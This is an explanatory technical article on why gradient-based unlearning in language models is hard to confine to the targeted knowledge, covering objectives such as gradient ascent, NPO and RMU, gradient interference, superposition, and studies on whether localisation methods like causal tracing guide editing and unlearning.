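# Why gradient-based unlearning of a concept from a language model is hard to confine to the harmful part

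## How a language model is trained to forget

Machine unlearning aims to remove something a model learned in training. Early work responded to privacy law, particularly Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A model that has memorised such data still contains it after a company deletes the original file. Developers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books and hazardous knowledge, such as methods for building biological weapons or attacking computer networks. For large language models, most of these techniques are gradient-based, meaning that the developer resumes training with an altered objective so that the model does worse on examples of the unwanted material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the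 dominance of this approach to its compatibility with existing training software and its ability to scale to billions of weights.

Training can easily lower a model's performance on a topic, but the damage is hard to confine to that topic, partly because of how training works and how a network stores what it has learned.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its weights. A large model has billions of them, and there is no index of which weights hold which fact.

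The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, and each number states how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a little way against its own slope:

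$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. In a toy model with two weights, if the gradient on some example is $(2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step changes the weights by $(-0.2, -0.1)$ and lowers the loss on that example by about $0.1 \times (2^2 + 1^2) = 0.5$. Training repeats this step over an enormous body of text.

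### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The usual definitions of unlearning come from data removal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model trained on some dataset and splits that dataset into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like the retrained one.

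In principle, no method is better than retraining the model without the unwanted data. But retraining means paying for the whole training run again, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplicity Prevails* that it also requires access to the full training set. A company that receives a stream of deletion requests would have to pay repeatedly. Researchers therefore look for a cheaper adjustment that produces a similar model, and they use retrained models mainly as a benchmark in small experiments.

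The best-known such experiment is TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 (a short extra round of training), then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them during fine-tuning, so retraining it without the unwanted authors means repeating just that step.

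### Four ways to write the objective

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The developer minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ means the average over the forget set. This is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, so each step pushes the probability of the forget examples down. The intuition, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is that ascent approximately reverts the original training on those examples. Shankar and colleagues conclude from the later literature that it does not: ascent takes the weights along a new path and leaves much of the underlying representation in place. The exact correction for removed data depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

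Unlike ordinary training, gradient ascent also does not weaken as it succeeds. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Ordinary training raises $p$, so the slope shrinks as the model learns an example, and at $p = 0.99$ it is only 0.01. Ascent lowers $p$, so the slope grows towards its maximum of 1 and stays near it even after the model has forgotten the example. The loss also has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic-regression model, that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps. On the TOFU benchmark, they found that general performance dropped to zero and the model began to produce gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

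Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Unlearning can raise the loss on the retain set, and the second term directly counteracts this rise.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. It borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeps only the rejected half, and treats every forget example as a rejected answer:

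$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $r = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before unlearning. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by the weight $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight shrinks as $r$ falls. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is about 0.18 when the response's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. In the same logistic-regression setting, the distance from the starting parameters grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

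That starting value of 1 is also a weakness. Fan and colleagues observed that NPO behaves much like plain ascent during the first pass over the forget set, and that much of the damage to general performance happens then. Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the length of the response, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

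where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Long responses, which turned out to be easier to unlearn, then receive a gentler push.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it as

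$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drives every forget example towards the same meaningless point, and the second holds retain examples where they were. The layers above then receive noise in place of the content, and the model answers wrongly or incoherently.

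*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that RMU is still one of the most widely used methods, and illustrates how blunt it is. If the forget text states that somebody's father was a florist, RMU pushes the activations of every token towards the random point, including tokens that carry only grammar. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), another survey, therefore classes RMU as suppression, meaning that it controls the model's output without aiming to delete the underlying knowledge. The survey classes ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove that knowledge, but adds that whether they succeed is in doubt.

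Fan and colleagues compared most of these objectives on TOFU by training a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to forget 5% of the authors. Forget quality in the table is the p-value from a test for differences between the unlearned model and the retrained one, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The other columns give the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, where 1 is a complete match. Both NPO and SimNPO included a retain term.

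| Model | Forget quality | Real authors | World facts | Retained fictitious authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

SimNPO passes the forgetting test almost perfectly and barely changes answers about real authors or world facts, but its score on the fictitious authors it was supposed to keep (last column) falls from 0.98 to 0.54. Retraining barely lowers that score. Of the material the model should keep, these authors are the closest to the forgotten material, and SimNPO damages the answers about them even though its retain term trains on exactly those answers. The experiment cannot show whether this happens because the answers resemble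 the forget set in form or because the model learned both in the same short round of fine-tuning.

The order of the last two rows also doesn't hold everywhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO, which has no term tying it to the original model, often drifts far from that model and loses a lot of general performance, even with a retain loss. Giving the retain loss more weight only partly solves this. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 alongside NPO, both forgetting and general performance improved, perhaps because the model kept its sentence templates and lost only the facts. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 improved general performance further but made forgetting worse.

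### The first-order rule

A short calculation explains why neighbours suffer. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set. An ascent step changes the weights by $\eta g_f$. Over a small enough distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so the retain loss changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's movement times the slope of the retain loss in that weight:

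$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\, (g_f \cdot g_r)$$

The dot product $g_f \cdot g_r$ is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. It is large and positive when they point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

In the toy model, $g_f = (2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, so one ascent step raises the forget loss by 0.5. If the retain gradient is $(1, 2)$, its dot product with $g_f$ is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$, and the retain loss rises by 0.4, nearly as much as the forget loss. If the retain gradient were $(1, -2)$, the dot product would be zero and the step would leave the retain loss unchanged to first order. If it were $(-1, 1)$, the retain loss would fall by 0.1.

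The same dot product also determines how training on retain data affects forgetting. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) finds that when the gradients align, an ordinary training step on retain data also lowers the forget loss, which undoes some of the forgetting. The dot product also determines the least damage to retained performance at which a given amount of forgetting is possible. The calculation is not limited to gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) multiplies the gradient of any unlearning objective with the gradient of a chosen performance measure, which gives a common scale for comparing objectives.

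Several methods use the rule to choose a better step. Gradient difference with $\lambda = 1$ moves the toy weights along $(2,1) - (1,2) = (1,-1)$. The forget loss then rises by 0.1 and the retain loss falls by 0.1, as intended, but the forget loss rises only a fifth as fast as before. In a real model, one gradient may be much longer than the other and dominate the difference. Bu and colleagues therefore scale both gradients to the same length before subtracting, according to Ren and colleagues.

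*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) removes from the forget gradient only the part that lies along the retain gradients. In the toy model, that leaves $(1.2, -0.6)$. Its dot product with the retain gradient $(1, 2)$ is zero, and a step with the same learning rate raises the forget loss by 0.18 instead of 0.5. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the less remains after the subtraction, and if they are parallel, nothing remains. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update to a whole weight matrix into separate directions. Along any direction where the two objectives conflict strongly, a step that improves one must worsen the other.

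A cruder method is gradient masking, which sets part of the gradient to zero so that an example can change only chosen weights. Without a mask, the retain loss in the toy example rises 0.8 times as much as the forget loss. If only the first weight can change, the forget loss rises by 0.4 and the retain loss by 0.2, which lowers the ratio to 0.5. If only the second can change, the forget loss rises by 0.1 and the retain loss by 0.2, which raises the ratio to 2. According to Ren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues use gradients to sort the weights. They freeze those that matter for general performance, apply gradient ascent to those tied to the forget set, and train the others on retained material. Masks can also be used during the original training, so that a topic's examples change only the weights set aside for them.

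The rule describes only one small step, but unlearning takes many, and both gradients change along the way. Curvature adds further damage that grows with the square of the step size, so perpendicular gradients do not guarantee safety over a long run. Also, $g_r$ covers only the examples in the retain set, so a projection or mask computed from encyclopedia articles is not guaranteed to protect a skill that those articles don't require.

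### Why the two gradients overlap

Shankar and colleagues describe knowledge as spread out and entangled across a model's weights. If each fact instead had its own weights, $g_f$ would be zero wherever $g_r$ was not, and their dot product would be zero. Spread and entanglement are different complications, and a layer with two neurons is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the layer represents a harmful feature by the activation pattern $H = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a benign one by $B = (0.6, -0.8)$. Storage is distributed, meaning each feature uses both neurons, so switching off either neuron would damage both features. But the patterns are perpendicular, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, so an edit that removes only the direction $H$ leaves $B$ untouched.

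Now suppose the layer also represents a third feature, $C = (1, 0)$, which is useful and harmless. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so $C$ has to overlap with another feature. Its dot product with $H$ is 0.8. Removing the direction $H$ turns $C$ into $(0.36, -0.48)$, so a later layer that detects $C$ by taking the dot product with $(1, 0)$ now gets 0.36 instead of 1. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, and the features overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most texts, so two overlapping features seldom interfere.

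The overlap also appears in the gradients. Suppose a later layer computes a score by multiplying the two activations by two weights and adding the results. The gradient for those weights is the activation pattern multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the score. A forget example that activates $H$ and a retain example that activates $C$ therefore have gradients whose dot product is proportional to 0.8. If a higher score would lower the loss on both examples, gradient ascent on the forget example raises the loss on the retain example. For $B$, the dot product is zero. In a real model, developers don't have a list of such directions. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for changing activations without regard to which features they contain, when the knowledge lies in overlapping parts of the representation.

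### Removing data and removing a concept

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can specify the forget set. This is reasonable for a deletion request, because the person's records are the forget set, the remaining data are the retain set, and success is measured against the retrained model.

No one can list every document that taught a model a concept or a capability. An immunology textbook and a news report may both have helped it learn how to work with dangerous viruses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues withhold the questions from the unlearning method, so it has to remove a whole domain using limited samples. Their forget sets were biology research papers and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and their retain set was general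 encyclopedia text. They also built retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but got better results without them, because material so close to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

CUT, the first version of Li and colleagues' method, resembled RMU but pushed activations along a direction computed by contrasting prompts about novices and experts. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, MMLU scores for virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those for college biology and college computer science changed little. Li and colleagues say that the method removes too much. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss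 of general ability.

Success is also harder to define here. *Forget What Comes Next* can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one on some benchmarks, but on WMDP it has to set a target in advance, which is the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing. That target is debatable because a competent biologist with no knowledge of weapons would probably beat chance on many of the questions by ruling out implausible answers. A model that scores exactly 25% may therefore have lost some legitimate biology too.

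Which weights carry the concept, what else those weights do, and which way they should move are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Choosing a mask requires answering the first, but in a distributed network the concept may account for only a small part of what each of a great many weights does. The retain gradient helps with the second, but only for the examples in the retain set. On the third, gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. A developer could know exactly where the concept sits, and everything else that depends on the same weights, and still have no reason to think that this direction leads to the model that would have existed without the concept.

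## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to change it?

Many unlearning methods use attribution to score a model's weights, neurons or layers by how much they contribute to a behaviour, then train only the highest-scoring ones. The idea is that if a model stores a fact in a few places, changing only those places should remove the fact and leave everything else alone. This assumes that the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to change it.

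Researchers first used model editing, in which a developer replaces one fact with another, to test whether finding where a fact is stored shows where to change it. They found almost no evidence that it does. A second group argued that the earlier work had used the wrong methods to locate facts. A third group tested the idea directly on unlearning, in models where they had chosen where the facts were stored.

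### How causal tracing works

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Several studies had suggested that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge before Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. This method estimates which layers carry a particular fact while the model processes a prompt.

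Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save the activations at every layer and token position. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input, and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
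3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token position put back the saved activation. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the probability of "Seattle".

The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, its tracing effect would be 0.5. Restoring the activation at each layer and position in turn gives a grid of scores. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time, which gives a larger effect than restoring one. They used the highest score across positions as each layer's score.

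A high causal tracing score means that an activation carries enough information to recover the answer after noise has removed that information from the input. Causal tracing never changes a weight, so it does not measure the effect of changing one.

### Tracing scores and editing success

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to design an editing method called ROME, which makes a small calculated change to one MLP weight matrix in a single layer. Tracing effects were largest, on average, in early layers, so they edited an early layer. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default. It worked well there, which seemed to support the idea that finding where a fact is stored shows where to edit it.

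But an average over many facts is a poor guide to any one of them. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many had their highest tracing scores outside layers 4 to 9, the range in which ROME and its successor MEMIT can successfully edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and checked whether edits worked better at layers where that fact's tracing score was high. They measured success by the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

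At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there tended to be slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression across all the layers also found little relationship between the two. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score, while the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised that to 94.8%.

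ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. Scores vary more with other editing methods, but tracing did no better at explaining them. When Hase and colleagues instead fine-tuned the MLP of one layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 75.8%.

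Hase and colleagues found almost the same result when they looked only at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. This check addresses the possible objection that any layer would do because every layer stores part of every fact. The result also held for a second dataset, for the older model GPT2-XL, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

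The experiment closest to unlearning was fact erasure, where the aim was to lower the probability of the true answer without putting a new one in its place. Across four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 0.3 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer did alone.

Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit changed the model's answers about similar subjects. For example, an edit to the fact that Paris is in France should not change the model's answer about which country Marseille is in. In the erasure experiments, the choice of layer explained between 1% and 5% of the variance in these unwanted changes, and adding the tracing results explained less than one percentage point more. So tracing did not help to find a layer where an edit would be effective or one where it would spare neighbouring facts.

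The best layer to edit also depended on the measure. Early layers were generally better for rewriting a fact, and later ones for preserving the subject's other properties. A developer who cares about both has to weigh one against the other, and can't choose a layer just by knowing where the fact is stored.

Tracing helped most in an artificial task designed to resemble it. The researchers added noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing then added up to 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. This suggests that the difference between noisy and ordinary prompts causes part of the mismatch, but most of the mismatch remains even when the prompts match.

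Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information travels during a computation, which is a separate question from where changing the weights works best. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Their evidence comes from two older models and short English prompts about simple relations. Most of the edits also targeted a single fact, whereas unlearning usually trains on many examples at once.

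### Unlearning inside and outside the right weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They tried to make two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (7 billion weights), forget 10% of the TOFU authors.

To confine the updates, they divided each MLP into small units. An MLP's output can be written as

$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

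Here $v_i$ is a row of weights called a value vector, and $m_i(x)$ is a coefficient that depends on the input. Some researchers interpret this as a kind of memory, in which the coefficient measures how well the input matches an entry and the value vector holds the entry's content.

Lee and colleagues tested three ways of scoring the value vectors:

- Activations multiplies the size of a vector's coefficient by the length of the vector and averages the result over the tokens of the answer. A vector scores highly if it contributes a lot to the MLP's output on the forget set.
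- MemFlex computes gradients on forget examples with randomly replaced answers, and on retain examples. It selects vectors whose forget gradient is large and does not point in nearly the same direction as the retain gradient.
- WAGLE estimates each weight's contribution to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interference with retained knowledge. The penalty is based on the same products of gradient entries as the first-order rule.

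For each method, the researchers applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors and froze everything else. For comparison, they did the same with three random selections, each containing 10% of the vectors.

The results are hard to compare because a method can appear to forget well simply by damaging the model more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, producing a series of models from no unlearning to full unlearning. They summarised each series with two measures. The trade-off score is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, where both depend on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The other measure is forget quality at the point where general performance has fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, and values closer to zero are better.

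| Value vectors updated | Trade-off score, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Trade-off score, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did better than every attribution method in every column, though some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On Llama, for example, WAGLE's trade-off score is within the spread of the random runs. The usual pass mark for forget quality is a p-value of 0.05, which corresponds to a score of about −1.3 or −3, depending on the base of the logarithm. No selection came close to that while keeping 95% of general performance.

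This result has two possible explanations. Attribution may fail to find the right weights, or finding them may not help. To separate the two, a researcher has to know where the knowledge really is. Checking one attribution method against another would be circular, as *LACUNA* (2026), a test built around known storage weights, points out. Lee and colleagues therefore put the knowledge in place themselves:

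1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, which gave them a model that had never learned about the authors in the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random, froze all the other weights and trained the model on the forget set. Everything the model learned about those authors therefore had to come from changes to the chosen vectors.
3. They ran unlearning twice from this point. One run could update only the vectors that had been trained on the forget set. The other could update only a different random 10%, none of which had changed during that training.

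The run on the storage vectors represents perfect localisation. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on two models, using two measures and four unlearning objectives: NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and a preference method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". The storage vectors gave the better average in nine of the 16 resulting comparisons and the other vectors in seven, and none of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was at least 0.3).

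Perfect localisation helps very little, if at all, under these conditions. The average trade-off scores differed by at most 0.007, and the scores ranged from about 0.44 to 0.64. A small advantage is still possible, because there were only five seeds and a high p-value does not prove that two things are equal.

The model before unlearning differs from the ideal model only in the storage vectors, so resetting those vectors to their earlier values would produce the ideal model exactly. Yet unlearning did not reach this solution, because its objectives push down the probability of certain answers and contain no information about the earlier values.

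Lee and colleagues tested whether a more direct objective would show a benefit from localisation. They trained each layer's MLP to match the output of the corresponding MLP in the ideal model, which a real developer would not have. Even then, updating the other vectors reproduced the ideal model's outputs about as well as updating the storage vectors. They ran this test only on Llama. They conclude that the set of weights to change is "not strictly determined", meaning that quite different sets can give similar results.

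The controlled experiment is artificial, because ordinary training changes all of a model's weights at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained that way. They also studied only MLPs. They adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to score whole value vectors, although MemFlex was designed for larger units and WAGLE for single weights.

### Looking a fact up and extracting the answer

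In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Guo, Syed and colleagues had already replied to Hase and colleagues. They agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argued that a different kind of localisation is a better one.

Their argument depends on how a model recalls a fact. Suppose a prompt asks which sport an athlete plays. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the activation at the athlete's name. Guo and colleagues call this fact lookup. Later attention heads and MLPs then move the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word, a stage known as attribute extraction. If a developer damages only the extraction stage, the model fails to answer the original prompt but still looks up the sport, which other prompts may extract by a different route.

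Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. So does attribution patching, which is a faster approximation. Restoring activations one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching instead uses a gradient to estimate the effect of every component at once:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

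Here $a$ is a component's activation and $s$ is a score for the correct answer. If an activation differs by 2 between the clean and corrupted runs, and the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. This estimate is based on a straight-line relationship between the activation and the score.

Guo and colleagues call both methods output tracing. They suspected that such methods favour extraction components, because these act on the answer most directly. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and in layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

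A probe doesn't work for more varied facts because they have too many possible answers. For those facts, the researchers first found the components that directly change the answer, then searched for the MLPs with the most influence through those components. This second search again measures the effect on the answer, but only the part that passes through the extraction stage.

The evidence that output tracing misses the lookup stage is mixed. In one set of edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the extraction MLP weights and 9% of the lookup weights. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction MLP weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so it did not favour extraction. Causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B on the sports facts.

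#### What changed when they trained the lookup stage

In the most direct unlearning test, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player in a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They used a loss based on $\log(1-p)$ instead of plain gradient ascent, which can push the probability of an answer below what a model that never learned the fact would give. They then tested the model on the original type of prompt and on multiple-choice questions.

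| Weights updated | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

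After training the components that attribution patching selected, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt, but it still chose it in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Testing only the original prompt would have suggested complete success. Training the lookup stage instead lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 11.0%.

The advantage over using no localisation is much smaller. Updating the whole model brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 19.6%, and scores were one percentage point lower on other athletes and 1.8 points lower on MMLU than with the lookup method. Guo and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures. Every athlete in the forget set plays basketball, so a model could also score low by avoiding that option. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and both models scored below that.

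A second task removed this shortcut. The researchers picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a different sport for each. The methods performed about equally well on the original prompt, but on multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup stage carried over far better than the others, beating the other localisation methods by more than 40%. When the researchers instead reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple choice. For a broader collection of facts, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

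Guo and colleagues also tested relearning. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the models recovered the sports of the other half. Up to 63% of these facts returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Updating the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of components gave competitive results, so the test does not show that localisation is necessary to resist relearning. On the broader facts, no more than 7% returned after any method, so the test could barely distinguish between the methods.

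The probe results may explain the difference. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from some early layers with almost perfect accuracy, although the model no longer gave that answer. The original sport was much harder to read after lookup edits. But in Gemma-2-9B, updating the whole model or all of its MLPs did about as well as lookup edits.

Training randomly chosen components removed little knowledge in the basketball test, leaving 95.2% accuracy on the original prompt, but this may be partly because of the learning rate. Guo and colleagues searched for good learning rates only for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, and gave random components the rate that suited causal tracing.

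#### Whether the findings conflict

Guo and colleagues' results are more compatible with those of Hase and colleagues than their disagreement suggests. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle MLP works better than choosing a layer by each fact's tracing score. The lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found are also early in the network. An early layer may be a good default because lookup happens there for most facts, even if a particular fact's tracing score peaks elsewhere. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

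The results of Lee and colleagues are harder to compare. They chose both regions at random from the entire model, so each contained value vectors from early, middle and late layers. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether it matters which stage of recall a developer changes. Their main measures also did not include multiple-choice questions or relearning, where Guo and colleagues found the largest differences. It is quite possible that the stage matters a good deal even if the exact value vectors matter little.

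### Why storage and the best place to change can differ

One reason is that damage to any one of several parts of a model can block an answer. If recall needs both lookup and extraction, for example, damage to either will stop the model from answering a given prompt. In the basketball test, training either the components chosen by attribution patching or the lookup MLPs reduced accuracy on the original prompt to roughly zero. Only the multiple-choice questions showed that the two interventions had changed the model differently.

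Value vectors within the same stage can also substitute for each other. For example, suppose each value vector is a single number and learning a fact raised $v_1$ by 1. The coefficients for $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are 1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a forget prompt, and 0.2, 1 and 0 on a retain prompt. Learning the fact therefore raised the MLP's output by 1 on the forget prompt and by 0.2 on the retain prompt.

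Lowering $v_1$ by 1 reverses both changes. Lowering $v_2$ by 2 also reverses the change on the forget prompt, but it leaves the output on the retain prompt 1.8 below its original level. Lowering $v_2$ by 0.2 and $v_3$ by 1 reverses both changes without changing $v_1$. A developer who can adjust a tenth of all the value vectors has many such combinations to choose from. But such a repair is only certain to work on the prompts used to calculate it. For example, a prompt that activates $v_3$ alone would now give a different output.

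The experiment with known storage vectors supports this explanation, because updating other vectors worked about as well as updating those. But Lee and colleagues had deliberately placed the knowledge in a tenth of the vectors, so applying the result to facts that a model learned in ordinary training is still an extrapolation.

Later layers may also override or compensate for what happens earlier. Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit to one layer can override information that the model has built up across many others, which would explain why ROME works at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. They did not test this idea, and they noted a problem with it. Each layer depends on receiving the right information from the layers before it, so it ought to matter which layer is edited.

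The probe results of Guo and colleagues support part of the explanation. If the original sport is still readable in early layers but the model gives another answer, something later must have changed the outcome. Late layers also suppress answers in some models trained to forget cybersecurity. But a probe shows only that information is present, not which components override it. The reverse process, in which later layers rebuild an answer after a developer has damaged an earlier stage, remains conjecture on the evidence of these three studies, because none of them isolates it.

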